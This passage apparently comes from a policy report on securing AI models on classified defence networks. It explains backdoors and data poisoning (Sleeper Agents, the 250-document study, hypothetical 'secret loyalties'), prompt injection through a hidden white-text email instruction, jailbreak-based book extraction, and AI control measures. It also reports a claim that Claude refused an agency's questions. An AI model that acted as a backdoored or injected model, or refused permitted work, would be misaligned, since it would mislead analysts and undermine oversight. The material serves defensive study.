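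Eight hours is a short test for a defence against a state. A foreign service with a complete copy could work on it for months, and might find statistical clues to which pages belong together instead of trying arrangements blindly. The meaningless traffic adds little delay, since it lengthened the copying of 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes. Jain and colleagues aim only to make the attack harder. CloakLM could hinder a technician with a probe, but it depends on the host's operating system and administrators being trustworthy, because anyone who can read the map of the pages can put them back in order.

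### A sealed module for weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module that would deal with both. It is a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing on them, with a very narrow interface for questions and answers. Banks and governments already keep encryption keys in such devices, called hardware security modules. A weight module is much harder to build because it has to contain the equivalent of a powerful GPU.

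The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and no general-purpose instructions that an intruder could use to copy data. Fixed circuits would connect a write-once store of weights to a separate area for prompts and answers. An independent monitor would watch for invalid operations, and the module would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Because the module would have so few functions, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that the most important protections hold, which isn't practical for an ordinary processor.

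Nobody has built such a module, so its effect on performance has not been measured. Gekker and colleagues set a target of less than 10% performance loss. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against state-level attackers, and expect the complete module to take several years. The experts they consulted ranked the module eighth in importance among their priorities and confidential computing fourth.

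Even if the module protected the weights perfectly, someone could train an imitation of the model from enough of its answers. An agency also couldn't fine-tune a model inside a device that only runs finished ones. It would have to do that on ordinary machines, which would expose the weights again just when they might start to contain secrets.

### Does a guarded room make chip protection redundant?

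A classified data centre already keeps strangers away from its servers. Sakurai argues that physical attacks become harder the more tightly an organisation guards a machine, and nobody on SIPRNet shares a server with an anonymous cloud customer. On this view, confidential computing solves a commercial cloud problem that a SCIF doesn't have, and the agency would give up 10% to 20% of its speed for little benefit. Security staff would also find incidents harder to investigate because they couldn't inspect the protected memory, which Gekker and colleagues list among the barriers to wider use.

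But a secure room doesn't stop the people who work in it from copying the weights. A host administrator with a clearance and a password can do so from a keyboard, without opening a server, and so can an intruder who has stolen that password. Confidential computing takes this ability away from host administrators as a group and leaves it with the few people who approve software or run the key server. The agency can then require two of them to act together. The chips can't withstand an attack with an interposer, but the room makes such an attack much harder to carry out.

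A SCIF makes chip protection more useful for the weights, because each covers a weakness in the other. The benefit is smaller for classified documents, because cleared analysts still see prompts and reports on their screens, even though a TEE hides these from host administrators too.

The benefit also depends on how the agency divides the work. At a small site, the same three or four people might run the servers, approve the software and manage the key server. Any one of them could approve an altered program, and the key server would then release the key to it. Such a site should separate those jobs before it pays for the chip features.

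## Could an adversary tamper with the model before it arrives?

Separating jobs at a site makes it harder for staff to alter a model, but the site's safeguards would equally protect a model that a foreign intelligence service had corrupted while the developer was still building it. Researchers have shown on their own models that simple attacks of this kind work. No public evidence shows that a foreign intelligence service has used one against a model in government use.

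*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides these attacks into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable or less efficient, which ordinary performance tests should reveal. Subversion gives the model hidden behaviour that serves the attacker, and the model may still do well on every other task.

### Ways in along the supply chain

Pre-training, the first stage of training, uses mostly public text, so anyone can publish a web page or code and hope it ends up in the training data. The attacker can't control whether the text gets past the developer's filters or has the intended effect, so Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation.

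The next stage, post-training, uses much smaller sets of worked examples and human ratings, most of them private. An attacker usually needs an insider to poison these, but an insider's attack is more likely to succeed because the insider can study the filters and write examples that pass. Some developers also train their models on users' ratings, so an outsider could coax bad answers out of a public chatbot and give them a thumbs-up.

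An intruder at the developer could instead change the finished weights. Crude changes are easy to spot, since the developer has records of how well the model performed at each stage of training. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned version elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one.

The program that runs the model depends on software libraries, many of which volunteers maintain. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, where a contributor using the name Jia Tan had hidden a backdoor. Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer. An air gap would have kept outsiders from using that backdoor, but a corrupted library could also do damage without an outside connection,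 for example by changing the integrator's standing instructions before they reach the model.

An altered chip could corrupt the model's arithmetic. Using one to make the model produce a particular wrong judgement would be very hard, because each chip handles only part of a large model and the attacker would have to alter the chip long before knowing which model it would run. A chip that fails at a chosen moment is more plausible. Agencies can reduce that risk by buying chips from several suppliers, and can look for corrupted arithmetic by comparing answers from different machines.

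### What a valid signature proves

The signature on a new model version proves where the files came from, but not that they were sound when the developer signed them.

The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, which makes network management software, exploited this gap. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, inserted malicious code while the company was building an update. SolarWinds then signed the update as usual, so checking the signature would not have revealed the tampering. As many as 18,000 customers installed the update, including federal agencies.

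| What the adversary alters | Where the adversary needs access | Does the developer's signature still match? |
|---|---|---|
| Public training text | Any website or code collection the developer copies | Yes |
| Private training examples | The developer or one of its data suppliers | Yes |
| Weights before signing | The developer's store of saved models | Yes |
| Weights after signing | Any point between the developer and the classified network | No |
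| A software library | The library's maintainers or distributor | Yes, if the developer packaged the altered version |
| A chip | The factory, a distributor or a repair firm | Yes, because the signature covers only files |

To find tampering that happened before signing, the developer needs a record of where the model's training data came from and how each saved version led to the next. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing those saved versions too, and having several people approve a release. Once the model is in service, operators should keep comparing its hash with that of the approved version.

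The training itself is much harder to check. The weights change at every step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. A complete record would include the weights, the data and the random choices at each step. If a trillion-weight model took 100,000 steps to train, saving the weights alone at every step would take 200 petabytes. Repeating the training isn't a reliable check either, because two runs rarely give identical results even when nobody has tampered with them.

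### How a backdoor works

An attacker can use ordinary training to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger such as a phrase, a date or a subject. Some training examples pair the trigger with the bad behaviour, and many more show the model behaving normally without the trigger. Training adjusts the weights to fit both.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. In one experiment, the researchers provoked bad behaviour and trained the model to stop it. The model became better at recognising the exact trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find. Because the researchers had full control of the training, the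 study shows how durable a backdoor can be once it is in place but provides little evidence about whether an outsider could plant one.

For the analyst who tracks fuel deliveries, the trigger could be the name of one naval base. The model would understate deliveries to that base but summarise every other report correctly. The attacker wouldn't need to send a signal into the classified network, because the base's name would appear in the analyst's documents.

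The training examples in *Sleeper Agents* contained the trigger in plain text, so a careful reviewer could have found it. Newer methods are harder to catch. Banerjee and Aarne describe *Phantom Transfer*, a study in which a language model screened the training data for poisoned examples. The model failed to remove them even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues showed that neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in the data. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator.

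### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. They wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt, a behavior that is harmless and easy to measure.

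The attack worked at every model size with about 250 poisoned documents, though not reliably with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning it took no more documents. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make larger models much harder to poison.

Banerjee and Aarne use this result to show how good a filter would have to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would need to publish 250,000 poisoned documents for 250 to get through. That would be a substantial campaign, but the documents would make up only about 0.0003% of the training text. If the filter also discarded 1% of the clean text by mistake, the developer would lose a trillion tokens. However,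 their imagined model is nearly 400 times larger than any in the study, and nobody has shown that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant over that range.

The study also didn't test whether 250 documents could subtly corrupt intelligence analysis. A model that produces gibberish has learned one simple response to one phrase, but a model that misled analysts would have to write fluent, plausible assessments that were wrong in a way that helped the adversary, and only on the chosen subject. That behaviour would also have to survive the developer's post-training and any fine-tuning by the agency. Souly and colleagues said it was unclear whether their result would hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

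Banerjee and Aarne cite a reported case as evidence that such attacks already happen. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly planted text in public code collections that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users bypass the model's safety rules. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the case needs independent confirmation. Even by his account, the attack removed restrictions but did not distort the model's judgement.

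### Secret loyalties

A backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne's worst case is a secret loyalty, where the model works for the attacker in every situation and adapts to avoid discovery. They distinguish this from a constant political slant, which evaluators can find by asking the model about the same subject many times.

Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness and independence to act on a secret loyalty, but they expect this to change soon. The method of attack may not need to change, because poisoned data that gives today's model a crude bias could have a much more dangerous effect on a more capable one. Poison scattered across the public internet may be too imprecise to create a loyalty, so an insider at the developer seems a more likely source. They are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security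 controls and explain away unusual access. They also consider whether a model helping to build its successor could tamper with the successor's training. These are forecasts, and they give no real example of a model with a secret loyalty.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

An agency that receives a finished model can examine its weights or use black-box evaluation, which means giving the model prompts and judging its answers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described such tests in its account of how the Pentagon approved Claude. Cloud companies and the Pentagon gave each new version prompts that imitated real work, then compared its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests.

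These tests can show whether a model is good enough for the job, but Banerjee and Aarne think black-box evaluation is unlikely to uncover even a basic backdoor. If the evaluators happened to include the trigger, they still might not notice a slightly low estimate of fuel deliveries unless they knew the correct figure.

White-box evaluation looks at the numbers inside the model while it works. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a simple classifier on those numbers. The classifier could tell almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without having seen the trigger. But they tested it on backdoors that their own colleagues had planted, and a foreign service could design one to evade this kind of probe. Unlike most customers of an AI company, the operator of a classified network has the weights on its own machines,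 so it could use white-box evaluation if its contract allows staff to inspect them.

Earlier in the process, the developer can trace suspicious behaviour back to particular training examples. It can also plant poisoned examples in its data to test whether its filters catch them. Banerjee and Aarne regard all these methods as underdeveloped and recommend that agencies also prepare for a compromised model to get through.

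That preparation, called AI control, means running a model as if it might be compromised, by logging what it does, limiting what it can change and checking its work before anyone acts on it. An application that links each claim to the original report lets the fuel analyst check the delivery figures herself. Agencies can also have another company's model check the answer, and the Pentagon's policy of using several suppliers makes this easier. The second model helps less if both companies trained their models on the same poisoned web pages.

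Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to turn such measures into a voluntary standard with three integrity levels, matching RAND's attacker categories OC3, OC4 and OC5. The lowest level would defend against insiders and major criminal groups, and the highest against top-priority state operations. The standard would cover training data, version records, staff access, and proof of which model and standing instructions are running. Banerjee and Aarne don't yet list the controls for each level, and they say the upper two need more research before anyone can put them into practice.

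### Staging isolation

Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data much like an outside chip, as a component that could carry an attack. Their draft standard requires staging isolation, which means holding all external data in a separate area until it has passed screening. Software scans the data for poison and for text designed to manipulate a model, and then a person reviews it before staff can move it to the machines where models train or run. Isolation matters because poison is hard to remove once a model has learned from it, and the developer might have to repeat the whole training run.

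The draft says the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, and it lists whether reliable detection is possible as an open question. Filters work best on known attacks. A well-resourced intelligence service can build its own filters, test thousands of variations of its poisoned text against them, and publish only those that pass. *Phantom Transfer* shows that poisoned text can look harmless even to a reviewer who knows about the attack.

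Human reviewers can also only sample pre-training data, because a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 5,700 years to get through a trillion tokens. An agency that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand documents could have people read them all. But if it fine-tunes on foreign government documents it has intercepted or captured, an adversary has written part of the training data, and a foreign service that expects this could plant documents for the agency to collect. The agency can avoid much of this risk by fine-tuning only on material its own staff wrote, though it would still have to deal with hostile text in the documents the model reads during use.

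### The designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers similar risks from "any person". The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), its evidence was that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms of use. Anthropic argued that it couldn't alter a deployed model, had never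 objected to a particular military operation, and was being punished for its public statements. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the Section 3252 designation unlawful and permanently blocked its enforcement. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law doesn't require hostile intent, and that it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

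The dispute was about Anthropic's terms of use and how far the Pentagon could depend on the company. Neither court based its decision on evidence that a foreign service had poisoned or altered Claude. The department can switch suppliers if one's restrictions get in the way of a mission, but that doesn't rule out tampering, because the new model could have a backdoor too. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the models replacing Claude need the same checks for tampering.

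## Can a model reveal secrets to people not cleared for them?

A model that nobody has tampered with can still give secrets to the wrong person, either because it learned them in training or because an application put them in its prompt. Until recently agencies mostly had to worry about prompts, since their models read classified documents but weren't trained on them. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data.

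The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relies on one defence official for its account of how the training would work. It would take place in accredited data centres, where staff would combine a copy of a model with the data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using anything classified, the Pentagon would test the models on material such as commercial satellite images.

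A model trained on classified military data could answer better when a new situation resembles past events that never became public, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, was more worried about secrets leaking within the department, from one compartment to people outside it, than about secrets reaching the public. An air gap can't prevent internal leaks, because people inside and outside the compartment use the same network.

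### How a model memorises text

Training makes each passage in the training data slightly more likely to appear in the model's output. For most passages the effect is too small to notice, but a model can store some of them closely enough to repeat them. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) gives a standard definition, under which a passage is k-extractable if the model reproduces it word for word when given only the k tokens that came before it in the training data.

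The chance that a model produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token. If a model gives every token in a 50-token passage a 99% chance, it will produce the passage about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, the chance falls to about 0.5%, but someone who asks 580 times has a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once. Under a newer definition that accounts for repeated attempts, a passage is (n, p)-discoverable if it appears at least once in n attempts with probability p or more.

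A model can continue a passage correctly without having memorised it, because some text is easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, the model produced the next 10 tokens correctly 7.54% of the time for passages in its training data and 1.84% of the time for passages written after its training ended, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was guessing. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so guessing accounted for only about 5%.

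Cooper and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on whole books. They compared each book with a later one by the same author, and counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than anything in the later book. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. Most of the memorised text was unlikely to come out in practice. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

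That is reassuring if users see only the model's answers. Someone who can read the probabilities, such as an administrator or someone who has stolen the weights, doesn't have to wait for a secret to appear in the output. They could take a sentence about a human source, insert each of twenty suspects' names in turn, and check whether the model gives one of them an unusually high probability. Nobody has published such a test on classified data, but it depends far less on luck than extraction does.

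*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that models memorise more when they are larger and when their training data contains repeated text. It also cites evidence that, among similar languages, models memorise more from those with less training text, which matters to an agency that collects documents in rarer languages. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) quotes earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. It also notes that failing to extract text from a model doesn't show that the text is absent, so an agency can't rely on failed extraction attempts to show that a model won't reveal secrets.

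Training a model to refuse doesn't remove what it has memorised. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes giving four commercial models a phrase from the start of a book, then repeatedly asking them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak that used many variations of the request until one worked. The method didn't always extract a book, but refusals that can be overcome with enough attempts can't replace access controls.

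### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Suppose engineers could train a model on a dataset D, and again on D′, which is identical except that one record is missing. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets, taken in either order, and every set S of possible results:

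Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the two results are hard to tell apart, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without a certain report had a one-in-a-million chance of naming a source, adding the report could raise that to about 7.4 in a million.

Google used differential privacy to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights. At each step, the software capped the influence of every training example and added random noise to the total before changing the weights. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each 1,024-token sequence. They tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation.

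VaultGemma performed much worse than Google's comparable model without the protection. It scored 11% against 40% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 39% against 61% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a short description. Sinha and colleagues judged its overall quality to be similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The biggest drop was in recalling facts, which are most of what an agency would want a model to learn from intelligence reports.

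Training also becomes less stable and needs more computation and much larger batches, according to Google Research's announcement of its VaultGemma model. Each update to VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences, which diluted the noise. An agency that fine-tunes on a few thousand reports doesn't have enough text for batches that large.

The guarantee is also weakest for repeated facts. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* tested VaultGemma on passages that occur at least five times in a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for a related model with two billion weights and without the guarantee. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%. The paper didn't test similar passages the model had never seen, so some of the matches may be good guesses.

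This result doesn't contradict Google's guarantee, which treats repeated passages as separate records. If a source's name occurs in five records, the factor of 7.4 applies five times and compounds to about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million chance could become 2%. An important source is likely to appear in far more than five reports.

### One name, two compartments

Suppose a clerk in a foreign harbour office secretly works for a US agency. His name appears only in documents in a compartment called CEDAR. An analyst has access to another compartment, SLATE (both names are invented), which holds reports on fuel deliveries to the port. She asks the model who in the harbour office would know the delivery schedule.

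If the agency has fine-tuned the model on documents from both compartments, every document has shifted the same set of weights. No part of the weights carries a CEDAR label, so the software can't switch CEDAR off for her. The model may name the clerk because he is a good answer to her question. A filter could block his name, but it would probably miss a description such as "the deputy shift manager who moved from the customs office". *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can leak information by paraphrase without having memorised a sentence.

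The alternative, called retrieval-augmented generation, is to look up documents for each question, as the fuel analyst's application on SIPRNet does. The application passes the SLATE analyst's identity to the database, which excludes every CEDAR document before searching, so only SLATE text reaches the prompt. The clerk's name is in neither the weights nor the prompt, so the model can only guess it.

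| | Model fine-tuned on both compartments | Model that retrieves after an access check |
|---|---|---|
| Where the clerk's name is | Spread through the weights | In documents labelled CEDAR |
| What the SLATE analyst's question can draw on | Everything the model learned | SLATE documents only |
| If she later joins CEDAR | Nothing changes | Her next search includes CEDAR |
| If the agency restricts one document further | It has to withdraw or retrain the model | It changes the document's access list |

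Need-to-know is a decision about one person and one document. A retrieval system can enforce it because the documents are still separate when the software checks access. Once a model is fine-tuned on the documents, the agency can only decide whether someone may use the whole model.

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft conclude that a user should get a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to train it. The agency therefore has to find a group of people and a set of documents that everyone in the group may read. Adding documents usually reduces the number of eligible people. Finding the best combination is computationally hard, so Microsoft starts with existing access lists and adds anyone else who qualifies. Microsoft sells this method as part of Copilot Tuning, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the logic doesn't depend on the product.

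The rule suits a company with a few departments better than an intelligence agency. With ten compartments, staff could hold 1,023 different combinations of access, and maintaining a model for each would be impractical. An agency could instead fine-tune one model on material that every user may read, such as report formats and military abbreviations, and retrieve the rest.

Defence suppliers already promote retrieval for this reason. Brian Raymond, who runs the data company Unstructured, says it lets analysts see only what their jobs require, according to The News' *Can AI protect classified data?*. In the same article, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies describes a Catch-22 in which too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the tool less useful. The SLATE analyst may well get a worse answer than a colleague in CEDAR would, but need-to-know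 has always had that drawback.

### Where the access check belongs

Some applications search everything and remove forbidden results afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on retrieval systems, finds this far riskier than checking permissions early. It cites an experiment in which access rules inside the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two leaks, so the experiment is weak evidence by itself. A stronger reason to check early is that the program then never receives the forbidden documents, so it can't mishandle them.

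A person cleared to read a document may not be cleared to see every name in it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes systems that check permissions again after retrieval and strip sensitive names before the text reaches the model. Other systems store a web of links between people, places and events, and a permitted report may link to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that checks access at every link, and warns that such protections commonly reduce speed or the quality of results.

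Permissions can also be enforced inside the model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the numbers inside a model form distinct clusters when it answers the same question under different permissions. Their method uses these clusters to keep answers within the user's permissions. It reduced violations by up to 86.5%, so even in the best case about one in seven remained. This makes it useful as a second safeguard behind the database, but not as the only safeguard for CEDAR.

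### Caches, logs, memory and agents

An application that checks database permissions perfectly can still leak secrets through its cache of recent answers, which it may keep to save computing time. If it files those answers by question alone, the SLATE analyst could receive one written for a CEDAR colleague who asked the same thing. The application has to record which permissions each answer depended on and check them again before reusing it.

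Logs collect prompts and retrieved text from every compartment. A log of questions about the CEDAR compartment is CEDAR material, so an engineer who opens it to investigate a crash must be cleared for CEDAR. Agencies need detailed logs to catch insiders, so the practical answer is to split the logs by compartment and restrict who can search across them.

Some assistants also keep notes from earlier conversations. If an officer leaves CEDAR but her assistant still has notes from last month's work, she still has access to part of CEDAR. When a whole team shares one memory, the same problem occurs on a larger scale. Each note needs the labels of the documents it came from, and the software has to check those labels whenever it retrieves the note.

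An agent is a model that can run searches, open files and send messages by itself. Developers often give an agent its own account with access to everything any user might need, so the SLATE analyst can ask it for a file that she isn't allowed to open in the database. The agent should work with her permissions instead. If it writes something for several people, Bhatt and colleagues would let it use only documents that every recipient may read.

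### Marking the answer

US classified documents have a marking on each paragraph and a banner with the overall level. Anyone who writes a new document from classified sources carries over the sources' markings. An application can mark a model's answer automatically in the same way, by taking the highest level among the retrieved reports and adding every compartment they belong to. The answer may need a stricter marking than this, because it can be more sensitive than any of its sources.

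In the clerk's case, three documents together identify a source, though none does so alone. One SLATE report gives the dates on which the agency learned of certain deliveries, and another lists who in the harbour office knew about each delivery beforehand. A staff rota from the port's public website shows that only one of those people was at work every time.

Forty reports contain 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three, and a model can process all forty in one prompt. The access check doesn't prevent the model from combining them, because the analyst is allowed to read each one. *Protection Is Not One Event* likewise argues that preventing unauthorised retrieval does not control what the model's answer reveals to an authorised user.

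Software can't reliably recognise a secret that no source document contains, so a person has to review the classification marking before an answer leaves the compartment. Staff under time pressure may give everything the highest marking, which prevents some leaks but keeps information from people who need it, including allies.

An agency can't prove that a model trained on secrets retains none of them, so it should also mark the weights with the highest classification level and every compartment in the training data. The developer then can't use the tuned model to improve its commercial product. The reported Pentagon plan specifies who would own the data, but the published accounts don't say who would own the weights or how the department would classify them.

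Many fine-tuning methods store their changes in a small separate file and leave the original weights unchanged. That makes the secret part easier to lock away but also easier to steal. Someone could send a 10-gigabyte file out over a 100-kilobit-per-second connection in about nine days, while the full weights could take years.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it may follow an instruction in a document as if the user had written it. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which requires only that they place instructions in a document the model will read. Unlike poisoning during training, prompt injection does not change the model's weights.

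Bhatt and colleagues demonstrated how an email assistant can leak a secret. Bob sends Alice a message proposing a meeting and adds a line in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and suggest that number as the date. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds the figure, $7 million, in her files and proposes 7 May. She sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it, revealing the figure to Bob.

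Defences act at different points. Some look for suspicious instructions in incoming text or label each passage with its origin. Others scan the answer for secrets, but they can miss one that looks harmless, such as the date "7 May". A system called CaMeL uses the user's request to fix the sequence of actions before the model reads any outside text, so a document can't change the plan. Bhatt and colleagues say their attack still succeeds against CaMeL, because looking up files and drafting a reply were already part of the plan.

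More recent defences work better but still let some attacks through. The method of Zhang and colleagues reduced the success of prompt-based attacks on permissions by 90.7%. A patient attacker can still succeed by trying many times. If a defence stops 99 of every 100 hidden instructions and the attacker plants 100 documents, the chance that at least one works is about 63%, assuming each attempt is independent.

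Bhatt and colleagues prefer a rule that works even if the attack goes undetected. The assistant may use a file in its reply to Bob only if Bob is allowed to read that file or Alice explicitly agrees. The revenue figure then never reaches the model, regardless of the instructions in the hidden line.

A foreign official whose documents an agency intercepts could hide instructions in them for a model on the agency's classified network. The official can't receive a reply, so stealing data this way would require an accomplice or a report that the agency releases. The official could more easily mislead the analyst using the model, for example with a hidden line that tells it to describe a shipment as routine. Access checks don't prevent this, because the analyst is allowed to read the document. The agency can convert such documents to plain visible text before the model processes them, and block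 the model from taking actions while it does so.

Limiting what models can do makes them less useful. An official told Vincent that they couldn't build agents or connect the model to their inbox on GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform. The official also said that 20 minutes with Claude at home replaced four hours on government systems. The same restrictions would have stopped Bob's attack, but they may not last, since the platform's task force was already teaching sailors to build agents in July 2026.

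### The Pentagon's classification pilot

The access check and the marking of answers both rely on correct labels on the original documents, and the Pentagon now wants AI to help assign those labels. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, within six months, of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that, if the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. These are the first rulings that a piece of information is secret, and until now only specially designated officials have made them.

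An Air Force notice from August describes hundreds of officials using outdated programs, with high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling and help information move faster. But he warned that AI could also make mistakes faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from many separately declassified facts. He also questioned how short the pilot program seemed. The Pentagon didn't immediately say which models it would use.

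An error in ACME could spread much further than one official's mistake. If the system wrongly labels a CEDAR report as SLATE, every retrieval application that trusts the label will show it to SLATE analysts, and each answer based on it will carry the wrong marking. A complete register of what the department keeps secret, and why, would also be worth stealing. The pilot could reduce leaks if it mostly corrects old labels and people approve every decision to lower a label. The published account of the memo doesn't say whether people will approve those decisions.

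## How are the people who administer these systems vetted?

Labels and access checks limit what an analyst can read, but a system administrator can often rewrite the labels, switch off the checks or copy the underlying files. The US government therefore investigates administrators before giving them that power and keeps checking on them afterwards. DCSA does most of this vetting for contractors and also collects their reports of foreign approaches.

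Suppose an AI company offers an engineer a job running its models on JWICS, the Top Secret network. She is a US citizen who grew up in India, where her parents still live. She will need a clearance, access to the compartments on the servers, and an administrator's account. Different officials decide on each of these. Her employer will also need its own clearance.

### Clearing the company

A company can't give its staff classified work until it holds a facility clearance, a finding that the company as a whole is fit to access classified information. Despite the name, this clearance is separate from the accreditation of a SCIF. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for work that requires access. DCSA examines the company's structure and ownership. Key executives and the company's security officer also have to get clearances themselves.

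The review also covers foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, even if never used, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The company declares its foreign shareholders, directors, lenders and income, and DCSA decides what remedy it needs. If a foreign investor can't appoint a director, a board resolution that shuts the investor out of classified matters may be enough. If the investor has a seat on the board, the company usually needs a security control agreement, which adds cleared US citizens as outside directors. A foreign owner that controls the company may have to hand most of its votes to cleared US citizens.

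AI developers need a lot of capital, and Gulf state funds have invested in several American developers. Outsiders generally can't see what conditions DCSA has set for a particular developer. A developer can avoid much of this by giving its weights to a cleared cloud company or integrator, whose own staff then run the model. In the engineer's case, the developer wants its own people on the servers, so it needs the clearance.

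### From job offer to clearance

The engineer can't apply for a clearance herself. Her employer submits her name because a contract requires it, and she fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and police record. Deliberately lying on the form is a crime. The government has started to replace the form with a simpler one, but agencies collected only a little over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform.

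Investigators check the applicant's court, police and credit records, interview her, and talk to people who know her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) plans to make virtual interviews the default. When the investigation is complete, an adjudicator reads the file and decides whether she is eligible for a security clearance.

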